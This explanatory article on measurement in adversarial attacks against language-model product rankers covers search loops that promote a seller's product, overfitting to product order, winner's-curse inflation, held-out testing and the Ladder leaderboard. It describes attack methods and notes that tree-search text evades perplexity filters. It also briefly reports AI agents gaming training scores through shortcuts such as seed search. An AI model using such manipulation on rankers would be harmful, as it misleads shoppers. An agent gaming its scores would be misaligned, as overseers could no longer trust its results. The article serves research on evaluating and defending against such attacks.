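# Noise and overfitting when adversarial attacks on language models are compared

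## How does adversarial search against a language model work, and how is it scored?

Adversarial search is an automated loop that proposes inputs to a language model, scores the replies, and keeps the inputs that best produce the result the attacker wants. Most of the algorithms come from work on jailbreaks, where the search looks for wording that gets a chatbot to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses one of these algorithms to move a product up the list that a model recommends to a shopper. This attack is the main example here, and its success is easier to measure than a jailbreak's because a product's position in a list is already a number.

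### A shop with ten products

In one example, a shopper types a request into an online shop, the shop's software fetches ten matching products, and a language model (the ranker) reads their descriptions and returns the products in order of preference. One seller wants one product, the target product, to rank higher. The seller may edit that product's description but cannot change the competitors' descriptions, the shopper's request or the ranker. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a study of how a platform might catch such sellers, uses nearly the same set-up, with ten listings for almost every request, and notes that almost all attention goes to the top few places.

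Kumar and Lakkaraju asked a model to recommend an affordable coffee machine from a list of ten fictitious ones. The model almost never recommended one target product, which cost $199. They then searched for text to add to that product's information, and after 100 rounds of search the model listed it first.

Companies have a financial motive to try this in practice. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year, and that those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did. These figures count people who clicked a link in an AI service, so they are better evidence of the money at stake than of how any shop ranks its products. Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic, all meant to plant a lasting preference in an AI assistant's memory.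 This method differs from editing a description, but the motive is much the same.

Editing a product's description can work too, though not reliably. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop with eight products per category and had an AI system rewrite one product's description once. The product's market share among AI shoppers rose significantly in 25% of the experiments. The average rise was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model.

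### The search loop

A single rewrite is a guess. A search makes many guesses and uses the ranker's replies to choose among them:

1. A program proposes several versions of the text, often by asking a second language model for them.
2. It puts each version into the target product's description and sends the ten products to the ranker.
3. It scores each version by the place the target product reaches.
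4. It keeps the best versions, makes new ones from them, and repeats until it runs out of budget.

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 15 ways to manipulate such rankings, used a tree search of this kind. The search scored each candidate text by the target product's average rank across two random product orders, kept the best five candidates each round, and stopped after at most five rounds. It needed about 74 replies from the ranker per target product.

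Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, wrote the seller's aim as an equation. With n products, the one that the model mentions first scores n, the next scores n − 1, and a product it leaves out scores 0. If S(a) is the target product's score after edit a, the seller wants the permitted edit that maximises

E[S(a)],

where E is the average over two sources of randomness. One is the order in which the shop's software lists the products to the ranker. The other is the chance involved when the model writes its reply. No search can compute this average exactly. It has a handful of sampled replies for each candidate, two in the tree search above, and it keeps whichever candidate looks best on those. Much of the trouble in comparing attacks starts in that gap.

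Two settings, temperature and seed, control the randomness. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the temperature controls how it picks one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable piece (greedy decoding). At higher temperatures it picks less probable pieces more often, so the same input can produce different replies. A seed is the number that starts a random process, and changing it gives a new run of the same procedure. The search also has a seed, so two runs on the same product with different seeds can end with different texts.

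Temperature adds noise, but it is also one of the settings that define the system under test, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). An attack tested at temperature zero and again at one has therefore been tested on two different systems. Most jailbreak research uses greedy decoding (temperature zero), as *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes, although chatbots in ordinary use sample their replies.

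Product order matters just as much. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* reports a test in which nine recent models shopped from sets of ten listings in shuffled order. They bought an obviously fake deal 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% when it was anywhere else.

### What the attacker has access to

In white-box search, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A program can use them to calculate which small changes to the text would most raise the probability of a chosen reply, so it does not have to try changes blindly. However, this probability is only a stand-in for the attacker's real goal. Kumar and Lakkaraju's search raised the probability of a reply that opened with the target product, and they measured the product's actual rank from the replies afterwards. In black-box search, the attacker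 can only send inputs and read outputs, so the method works on any model that accepts queries.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the terms more strictly. Its white-box attacker knows everything about the system, and testers use such attacks mainly to see how the system holds up in the worst case. Anything between full knowledge and almost none is gray-box. By that standard, the "white-box" attacks in the ranking literature are often gray-box. For example, Nimase and colleagues gave their attack the ranker's weights but not the shop's prompt, which is the instructions the shop sends to the ranker with the product list. The weights helped little without the prompt, as their scores below show.

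Attacks also differ in how widely one text has to work. Kumar and Lakkaraju searched for text to promote one coffee machine, and another machine needed another search. *E-GEO* (2025) instead looks for a rewriting strategy that raises products' rankings across many shoppers' queries, on the reasoning that a seller cannot know what future shoppers will type. If each product gets its own search, the average score measures the search procedure. A single text or strategy used in every case faces a harder test, and its score measures that text or strategy, so the two kinds of score should not be compared directly.

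### From a rank to a score

Rank gain is how far the target product moves up after the seller changes its description. To compare lists of different lengths, researchers divide by the largest possible move:

normalised rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of products − 1)

A move from 8th to 3rd in a list of ten scores 5/9, or 0.56. A move from 3rd to 1st scores 2/9, or 0.22, though many sellers would pay more for it because shoppers tend to look at the top of the list.

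Nimase and colleagues used this score on 729 target products. For each product, they took the median rank over ten shuffled product orders, before and after the edit. The tree search averaged 0.179, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten. The same attacker model averaged 0.053 when prompted once for persuasive text, with no feedback from the ranker. The three white-box attacks scored between 0.013 and 0.031.

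The other common score is the attack success rate, the share of test items on which an attack succeeds. A judge decides what counts as success, and it can be a person, a fixed rule, or another language model. In the shop, a rule is enough, such as "the target product ranks first". After the tree search, 32% of target products ranked first, but 9% had ranked first before any edits. Nimase and colleagues therefore also report the share of target products that the edit itself moved into first place, which was 24%.

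Scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether the reply really gives harmful help, whereas an attack on rankings can be scored by the resulting rank. Pfrommer and colleagues name this as a main difference between the two settings.

A leaderboard ranks attacks by score. Nimase and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for each level of access to the model, and compare across leaderboards only to test whether more access makes an attack stronger.

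### Three ways a score can mislead

Suppose attack A moves the target product from 8th to 3rd and scores 0.56, while attack B moves it from 8th to 4th and scores 0.44. A may well be the better attack, but its lead has three other possible explanations.

One is random noise. Perhaps A's test runs happened to use product orders that favoured the target product, and a rerun with new seeds would put B ahead. Such noise averages out over enough repetitions, but tests are often small. Jailbreak researchers commonly use sets of 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. Its score is 50%, with a 95% interval (roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result) of 42% to 58%. They expect the real uncertainty to be larger because the model's sampling adds to it.

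With overfitting, by contrast, the gain is real under the conditions of the search but shrinks elsewhere, because the text exploits accidental features of those conditions. Kumar and Lakkaraju's second target product was an $89 machine that usually ranked second. When they ran the search with the ten products in one fixed order, the machine rose to first place and stayed there. When they shuffled the list, the added text was about as likely to push the machine down as up. Their 200 evaluations in the original order had shown a large improvement, so repeating that test would never have exposed the weakness. Shuffling the products during the search as well, a simple form of robust optimisation, made the text work much more reliably when the order changed. Overfitting can also occur with an entire test suite. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large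 Language Models* (2025) argues that many evaluations leave readers unable to tell a broad security improvement from overfitting to a known set of tests.

Finally, the score may measure the wrong quantity. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked language models used as jailbreak judges against 6,442 human-verified samples. On average the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, and their mistakes inflated the reported attack success rates. A bigger test with the same judge would reduce sampling noise but not the judge's bias. Chouldechova and colleagues use two terms from the social sciences for this distinction. Reliability concerns sampling variation, and validity concerns whether the number measures what it is supposed to measure. The shop has no model judge, but average rank gain is still the wrong quantity for a seller who profits only from first place.

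More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case. Nimase and colleagues took a fixed set of texts from StealthRank, one of the white-box attacks in the benchmark, and scored them twice on the same ranker. The normalised rank gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the benchmark's shared protocol. The two set-ups differ in how they format the model's input, list the products and word the query, and in whether they average over product orders. Nimase and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from overfitting to one format and how much from the change in what the script measures.

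That confusion could lead a shop to defend against StealthRank, the weaker attack, and miss the tree search, the stronger one. StealthRank scores 0.25 and the tree search 0.179, so StealthRank looks like the bigger threat. Its texts are garbled, so the obvious defence is a filter that flags improbable wording. But the tree search writes text that is on average more predictable than the original descriptions, so it passes such a filter.

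Noisy comparisons waste researchers' work, because researchers choose which attacks to extend and which defences to test partly by which attacks came out ahead in earlier comparisons. Beyer and colleagues argue that this noise slows the field down, but they also present counterarguments. Small tests take fewer resources and can be enough when an effect is large; they cite a study that made a convincing case with 50 samples. Image generation also advanced quickly on metrics that many people had criticised. Some testing needs no comparison, since one successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. Noise is mostly a problem when leads are small, such as A's one place over B.

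## Why is an attack optimised over many product orders, and does that prevent overfitting?

A shop's software lists products for the ranker in an order that the seller usually can't control. Researchers therefore search for text that works across many orders. This prevents overfitting to one order, but the text can still overfit to the particular competitors, the query, the shop's prompt or the ranker, because those stay the same throughout the search.

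### How much the order changes a ranking

The products that match a query have no natural order, so a ranker should return the same ranking whatever order the shop lists them in. But most language models process text from left to right, so their assessment of a product depends on its position in the list and what comes before it.

Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, measured the effect of position in lists of 25 items. They moved a film through all 25 positions without changing its text, choosing a film that there was no reason in the data to recommend. On average over many lists, the film ranked about three places higher in the output from the best position than from the worst. The best positions were a little way down the list, and the first position was one of the worse ones.

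They also found that moving a film to a favourable position raised it by 1.86 places on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its text raised it by 0.33. The edit was crude, so this doesn't show what a real search can achieve. But it does show that a text tested in one favourable order can get credit for a gain that came from the order.

Order alone can promote a product. Zhang and colleagues tried 50 random orders for each target and kept the best, without changing any text. This put 12% of the films in the top five even though their average rank was outside it. For Amazon books, the figure was 48%. Instructions to ignore the order, worded five different ways, left the film figure at 12% to 13%. The rankers were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest models. But the effect isn't limited to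 small models. The nine recent models in Search Engine Journal's test also chose the fake deal far more often when it came first.

### One order, the average order and the worst order

Write a for the text that the seller adds and π for an order of the products. The loss L(a, π) is a number that is low when the attack works well. In the coffee-machine attack it is

L(a, π) = −log P(the reply opens with the target product, given a and π),

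so a higher probability means a lower loss. A search can then aim at three different things:

- **One order:** find the a that minimises L(a, π₀), where π₀ is a single fixed order.
- **The average order:** find the a that minimises E[L(a, π)], where E is the average over random orders.
- **The worst order:** find the a that minimises the largest value of L(a, π) over a chosen set of orders.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a search has three candidate texts. The table gives the target product's rank with each text in five product orders. For simplicity, the loss is the rank.

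| Text | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6.6 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2.4 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 4 |

A search that uses only order 1 picks text A, which wins in that order and does badly in all the others. Averaging over the five orders picks B, and the worst-case objective picks C. Whether B or C is better depends on the shop and the seller's goal. If the shop shuffles its products at random, the seller will get the average result over many shoppers. If the shop could choose an order to blunt the attack, the seller would need to consider the worst case. A seller who profits only from first place is better off with B, because C never ranks first.

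Ten products can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, too many to try, so a search can draw a new random order at every step instead. The loss for one order is a noisy estimate of the average loss over all orders, but it is unbiased, so over many steps the search still moves towards text with a lower average loss.

This method came from work on image recognition. Researchers had found that a picture altered to fool a classifier often stops working after a slight change of angle or lighting. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used a method they called Expectation Over Transformation, which draws new random rotations, shifts and brightness changes at each step of the search. They then tested each of 1,000 altered pictures under 1,000 newly drawn transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. However,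 a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the picture.

Worst-case search is harder to run. At any moment only one condition is the worst, so the search works on that one, another becomes the worst, and progress can be unstable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, dealt with this by putting a weight on every condition. Written for K product orders, their objective is to choose a to minimise, and the weights w to maximise,

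Σ wᵢ L(a, πᵢ) − (γ/2) Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)².

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The second term penalises uneven weights. When γ is zero, all the weight can go to the worst order, which gives the worst-case objective. When γ is very large, every order gets a weight of 1/K and the objective becomes the plain average. The search alternates between improving a and moving weight towards the orders with the highest loss.

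Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on image classifiers. In one test, each picture came in six versions, such as flipped, brightened or cropped. Against one classifier, the weighted search raised the share of pictures for which the attack succeeded on all six versions from 56.5% to 63.6%, while average success across versions rose only from 87.3% to 88.6%. A harder task was to find one alteration that works on ten different pictures of handwritten digits. Against one classifier, the weighted search lowered average success on this task from 30.3% to 22.5% but raised the share of groups in which the attack succeeded on all ten pictures from 4.3% to 7.2%, so which approach did better depends on the score used.

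Worst-case results are also hard to compare between studies because they depend on how many product orders are tested. A researcher who tests a text in 1,000 orders will usually find a worse result than one who tests the same text in ten. An average is easier to compare because it does not systematically rise or fall as more orders are tested.

A text can do well on average and still vary widely between orders, as text B shows. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when defending a ranker. After they trained it on shuffled lists, choosing the best of 50 orders still worked on 11.7% of films, compared with 12.0% before. When they also penalised the ranker for scoring the same products differently in two orders, the figure dropped to 0.7%.

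### The coffee-machine experiment

Kumar and Lakkaraju used the averaging method on their two coffee machines, the $199 one that almost never appeared and the $89 one that usually came second. Their ranker was Llama-2, an open model from Meta.

The first search kept the products in one fixed order and ran for 2,000 steps per machine. The $89 machine took up to 1,000 steps to reach first place, compared with 100 for the other, but the texts optimised for both machines did well in 200 evaluations using that same order.

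They then ran another 200 evaluations, each with a new random product order. In each evaluation, they ran the ranker with and without the added text and noted whether the target product ranked higher, lower or the same with the text. If a reply left the product out, they ranked it below the whole list. The $199 machine ranked higher in about 40% of evaluations, the same in about 60%, and lower in a tiny fraction. For the $89 machine, rises and falls were about equally common.

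When the search also drew a new random product order at every step, both machines rose much more often and very rarely fell. Kumar and Lakkaraju report these results in charts and words, without percentages.

The two fixed-order results are less different than they look, because the machines started at different ranks. The model almost never mentions the $199 machine, so it is already at the bottom and has hardly any room to fall. The $89 machine starts in second place, so it can rise by only one place but fall by eight or more. The same text could therefore do little harm to the $199 machine and a lot to the $89 one. Counting rises and falls also ignores their size, so a move from second to first counts as much as a move from the bottom to first.

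The even split for the $89 machine is also ambiguous. The text may have helped in some orders and hurt in others, or it may have had no effect. If the model's replies varied by chance, the product would rise about as often as it fell even with an ineffective text. Running the ranker twice on the unedited list, in the same order, would show how often the product moves by chance.

The README for the experiment's code, reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms (2024), describes a catalogue file that lists the machines in increasing order of price. If the fixed order was the order in that file, the ranker saw the machines sorted by price, which the shopper had asked about, and shuffling removed that clue. However, the example prompt that Kumar and Lakkaraju print does not list the machines in price order, so the fixed order may not have been sorted by price.

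The code also lets a user choose a fixed or random product order separately for the search and the test. Kumar and Lakkaraju don't report how the text optimised over reshuffled orders performed in the original fixed order. That result would show how much lower, if at all, the steadier text's peak performance is.

### What the 200 evaluations measure

If a text raises a product in 40% of 200 independent evaluations, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 47%. This estimate is fairly precise, but it applies only to that text. Another search with a new seed could produce a text that works in 20% of orders, or in 70%, and further evaluations of the first text would not reveal this variation. Kumar and Lakkaraju report one text per machine for each search method. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a text can fail when the order changes and that reshuffling can help, but much weaker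 evidence of how large the improvement would be in a typical search.

The design is a sound test of new product orders. A search of 2,000 steps uses at most 2,000 orders, about 0.06% of those possible, so nearly every randomly drawn order in the test was one that the search had never used. Random drawing therefore provides a held-out test of order with almost no extra work.

Only the order of the products was new in the test. The nine competitors, the request, the instructions and the model were the same in every search step and every evaluation. Suppose the added text works because it makes one particular rival look expensive. That rival is on the list in all 3.6 million orders, so averaging over them does not remove the attack's dependence on it. The gain might disappear if the shop stocked a different rival, and only a test with other products would show this. An attack can also depend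 on the shop's prompt. In Nimase and colleagues' benchmark, order-shuffled attacks gained very little under a prompt that was not used in their search.

A search can also draw these conditions at random. It could change the competitors or the wording of the request at each step, or optimise across several rankers at once. The objective is still an average, but over a wider set of conditions, and the text can still overfit to whatever the researcher left fixed. Judging by the image results, a wider set may also make a successful text harder to find.

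The researcher has to choose which conditions belong in that set, and may choose wrongly. When Athalye and colleagues moved from simulated objects to real ones, they couldn't model the camera and printer exactly, so they searched over a rough approximation of lighting, camera noise and printing errors. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. In simulation, the average success rate over 200 objects had been 83.4%. Two objects are a very small sample, but the photographs did test whether the approximation was good enough. The equivalent test for product rankings would be to take a text from the simulated shop and try it in a shop the researcher did not build.

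### How later studies changed the test

Product order became a standard part of testing in later work, though the studies disagree about what earlier researchers had done. In *StealthRank*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025) kept the target product last in the list during the search, then describe testing it at random positions. This test is demanding because the search doesn't optimise the attack for those positions.

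Tang and colleagues also noticed that tiny changes to an attack text could stop it working. Between two consecutive evaluations, the search replaced a fragment of a word, and the product went from first place to not appearing in the reply. They attribute this to the model's sensitivity to wording. But if each evaluation used a new random position, as their description implies, the new position could also have caused the drop. Testing both versions of the text in the same set of orders would separate the two explanations.

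*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2026) introduced an attack called Rank Anything First (RAF) and retested the two older ones. Xing, Li and colleagues write that the earlier evaluations had always put the target product last, which was unrealistic and could bias the results. To make sure that an attack's lead did not come from a favourable position or one lucky run, they shuffled the test lists and repeated each experiment with ten seeds, which varied both the shuffles and the sampling of replies.

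The older attacks did far worse in this test than in Tang and colleagues' own test. The table shows the target product's average rank in lists of ten, with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker. A lower number is better for the attacker.

| Attack | Tested by | Books | Cameras | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | Tang and colleagues | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| StealthRank | Xing and colleagues | 6.68 | 5.20 | 7.34 |
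| Coffee-machine attack | Tang and colleagues | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Coffee-machine attack | Xing and colleagues | 6.70 | 6.83 | 5.85 |
| RAF | Xing and colleagues | 4.43 | 3.37 | 3.26 |

RAF had the best average rank in all twelve combinations of four rankers and three product categories, and on coffee machines with this ranker it led by more than two places. This is decent evidence that RAF is the strongest of the three attacks within this set-up. However, the shuffled test has the same limit as before. When Xing and colleagues tested the camera texts on GPT-5.1, RAF's average rank worsened from 3.37 to 5.76.

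It is harder to say whether the older attacks worked at all. Xing and colleagues take 5.5, the middle of a list of ten, as the average rank without an attack. By that standard, the coffee-machine attack did worse than no attack in all twelve combinations. But 5.5 is only right if every product takes a turn as the target and the ranker always names all ten. If it names three and the other seven each get a rank of 11, the average without an attack is 8.3, and a score of 5.85 would be a solid improvement. Kumar and Lakkaraju avoided this problem by running the ranker with and without the attack text in each product order. The newer test uses seeds better than theirs did, but it lacks this useful comparison.

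The cause of StealthRank's collapse is also uncertain. Tang and colleagues describe random positions in their test, and Kumar and Lakkaraju also tested shuffled lists, so the account in the RAF study fits neither paper as written. The code may have differed from the description, however, and if the earlier test did keep the target product last, overfitting to that position is the obvious explanation. Scoring the same texts twice, once with the target last and once at random positions, would show how much of the drop comes from order. Selection could also account for some of it. Tang and colleagues kept the text with the best rank after each round of the search, and if their published ranks came from those same rounds, they would be biased towards lucky results.

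## How does choosing the best of many attempts inflate an attack's score?

When a researcher tries many attacks and reports the best score, that score is usually too high. Each measured score combines the attack's true success rate with some luck, and the highest score tends to come from an attack that was lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It can happen even when nobody cheats and every measurement is done correctly.

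To see how large the effect is, suppose that k attacks have the same true success rate μ, and that a researcher measures each one with an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, attack i scores μ + sZᵢ, where Zᵢ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest of the k scores exceeds the truth by

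c(k) × s, where c(k) = E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)].

If Φ(z) is the chance that one draw falls below z, the chance that all k draws fall below z is Φ(z)^k. This is the distribution of the largest draw, and its mean, c(k), is 1.54 for k = 10 and 2.51 for k = 100.

For an attack success rate measured on n test items, s is √(μ(1 − μ)/n), which is 5 percentage points when the true rate is 50% and n is 100. If every attack has that true rate, the best of ten attacks will score about 58% on average, and the best of 100 attacks about 63%.

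| Attacks tried | c(k) | Excess with 100 items | Excess with 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 points | 8.1 points |

Choosing the best candidate within a search inflates its score in the same way. Suppose ten candidate texts have no effect on a target product, and the product's rank varies between product orders with a standard deviation of two places. If the search scores each text on two random orders, the scores have a standard deviation s of 1.4 places, so the best of the ten will seem to raise the product by about 2.2 places. The real gain from the tree search in Nimase and colleagues' benchmark was about 1.6 places.

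Real attacks differ in quality, so choosing the top score also tends to find a better attack. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for how much of the winner's lead is real and how much is luck. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of t, the winner's measured lead over the average attack is c(k) × √(t² + s²), and a share t²/(t² + s²) of that lead is real. With ten attacks and t and s both at 5 points, the winner leads by about 11 points, and half of that is luck.

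Hu and Tang studied programs in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better, which is the same kind of loop as an adversarial search. When they chose the best rewrite using 16 test items, its real lead over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of the measured lead, depending on the model and task.

### Shared test items make the excess smaller

The figures in the table assume independent errors, but attacks tested on the same items don't have them. If the test set happens to contain many easy items, every attack scores too high. That shared error can't change which attack comes first, so choosing the winner exploits only the part of the error that differs between attacks. If the errors of any two attacks have a correlation of ρ, the excess falls to

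c(k) × s × √(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.75 between the attacks' errors halves the inflation, from about 13 points to 6 for the best of 100 attacks. Two attack texts that differ by a few words will often succeed on the same items, so their errors are highly correlated. The errors of unrelated attacks are closer to independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same pattern in image recognition, where classifiers make such similar predictions that a test set stays useful for longer.

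Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this inflation in their own software, which searches for a good prediction model for a table of data. The software scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best result, while the two established programs it was compared with used the test data only once. In that comparison it seemed to beat them, with the best score on 57% of 513 datasets.

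Zhang and Zhao assumed the errors were independent and predicted an excess of up to 1.30 percentage points of accuracy, but they measured 0.27 points. They attribute the difference mainly to the shared test data. Part of it also arises because they approximated c(k) by √(2 ln k), which is about a quarter too high for 40 candidates, and measured the excess against a model that was already well chosen.

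Even this small bias changed some results, because the programs were often nearly tied. In a rerun on 104 datasets, choosing the model on the test data gave the software 37.5% of the wins, and choosing it on separate data gave 32.7%. However, most of its original lead came from using far more computing time than its rivals.

### Training, validation and test sets

The usual protection is to choose an attack on one set of items and report its score on another. Suppose a researcher has 300 shopping requests, each with its own product list. The search might use 200 of them, the training set, to write and improve the attack text. The researcher then uses another 50, the validation set, to compare the finished versions and to choose settings or decide when to stop. The researcher uses the last 50, the test set, only once, to score the chosen version.

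The winner's validation score is too high on average, because luck on those 50 requests helped it win. Its test score doesn't have this bias, because the test requests weren't used to choose the winner. But with 50 test requests, the score can still easily be several points off in either direction.

Keeping the sets apart takes some care when a program runs the search. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system of AI agents that do machine-learning research, hides the answers from the agents and scores their work itself. It uses one set of data to guide the search and a second only to pick the final version. Neither the agents nor the program that directs them receives the test scores.

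In *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) show how far training and held-out scores can diverge. They had AI agents design new attack methods and compared these with existing methods whose settings they tuned by a standard automated search. The table gives the loss (lower is better) on an artificial task with randomly drawn targets. For each agent, it shows the version with the lowest training loss, excluding a GPT-5.5 version that reached 0.09 through an unintended shortcut.

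| Method | Loss on training targets | Loss on held-out targets |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Same method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Designed by GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Designed by GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Designed by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Designed by Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

During tuning, the training loss kept falling while the loss on separate validation targets stalled. The best tuned method had a gap of 0.75 between training and held-out loss. Some of that gap may not come from tuning, because the untuned method already had a gap of 0.24. Tuning lowered the training loss by 2.08 and the held-out loss by 1.57, so about three quarters of the improvement in training loss carried over to new targets.

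The agents' results varied much more. GPT-5.5's method had a loss of 1.06 in training and 2.10 on held-out targets, while Kimi K2.6's had almost the same loss on both. These figures are rough because the agents trained on only five targets and the loss often varied by a point or more between targets. In a separate run, an agent that used shortcuts, including searching over random seeds, greatly improved its training score but not its held-out score.

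### How a test set wears out

A test set gives an unbiased score only while nobody uses it to make choices. In another experiment in *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues ran two searches of 100 iterations each and measured success rates on 40 queries that the searches had not used. For each search, they report the version with the highest success rate, 75% for one and 80% for the other. They measured success only on those 40 queries, so they must have used them to choose the versions, which in effect made the queries a validation set.

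The inflation in the two scores depends on how many versions Panfilov and colleagues tested on the 40 queries, which they don't report. If they tested 100 versions with independent errors and the same true success rate of 50%, the best score would be about 20 points too high. The versions were often small changes to earlier ones, so the real inflation is probably much smaller.

The strongest older method's score of 47.5% is also the best of many results on the same queries, so selection alone is unlikely to explain leads of 27.5 and 32.5 points. It could easily explain the difference between 75% and 80%, which is two queries. A larger problem is that an appendix gives 40% for the same version that scored 75%. Selection can't account for that discrepancy, so either one figure is wrong or they come from different tests. If 40% is right, that version did not beat the older method.

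Reusing the same items inflates a score more when each score guides the next attempt. Hu and Tang let their loops reuse the same items for up to 20 rounds, then scored the results on 600 items kept out of the loops. The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 reused items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Some loops started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, these showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but performance actually fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

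Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably help. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, and it took about a tenth of the resources that the search used. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case. A participant in a machine-learning competition repeatedly submits random guesses at a list of hidden yes-or-no answers and receives a leaderboard score for each submission. About half of the submissions score above 50% by luck. A majority vote of those submissions scores well above 50% on the leaderboard's items but does no better than coin flips on any others.

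With k submissions and n items, this excess grows in proportion to √(k/n). If the k attempts are fixed in advance, choosing the best one gives an excess that grows only in proportion to √((log k)/n). Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the first excess by ten and the second by about 1.4.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that reveals less. They describe it in terms of error rates. For success rates, it works like this:

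1. The leaderboard stores the participant's best published score and a step size, such as 5 points.
2. When a new submission arrives, the leaderboard scores it on the hidden items but doesn't show the result yet.
3. If the result beats the stored score by more than the step size, the leaderboard rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step, publishes it and stores it.
4. Otherwise, it shows the old score again.

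Suppose the stored score is 50%. A submission that scores 53% changes nothing, and the participant can't tell it apart from one that scores 30%. A submission that scores 57% moves the published score to 55%.

The leaderboard doesn't show small lucky gains, so the participant can't build on them. With a 5-point step, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions the participant makes, so the feedback can reveal little about the hidden items. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that the error in the best published score grows no faster than (log k/n)^(1/3), even if the participant tries to exploit the leaderboard.

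A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so the paper also gives a version that sets its own. This version compares each submission with the stored best one item by item, and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. The paper calls this test a heuristic because later submissions depend on earlier feedback, which violates the usual statistical assumptions.

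They tested this version in a simulation of the random-guessing trick with 4,000 hidden answers. An ordinary leaderboard became badly biased while the Ladder's bias stayed small, which is evidence that the Ladder protects against a dishonest contest. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting, so the rerun is evidence only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. A participant can weaken the protection by using many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

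Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used an even stricter version with AI research agents. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether its model had beaten the previous best. These agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores, so limiting feedback doesn't necessarily slow a search.

The guarantee is much weaker for small test sets. With 5,000 validation items and at most 50 attempts, Bertran and colleagues' formula guarantees that the first score is within 2.4 points of the truth and the seventh improvement within 4.7 points. With 100 items, a common size in jailbreak research, those limits grow to 17 and 33 points. These are worst-case limits and typical errors would be smaller, but 100 prompts are too few for a precise test, even with a Ladder.

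In practice, reusing a benchmark often does less harm than it could in the worst case. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new method beats the old one by a clear margin are already following something like the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful machine-learning methods can usually be described in a few words, and such a short description can hold little information about the quirks of the test data.

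This is less reassuring for adversarial search, which tries to raise a score using any wording that works. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise their score on it by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

### Choosing which result to submit

Selection can also happen before a result reaches a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people to vote between two anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model there and could publish only the best. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

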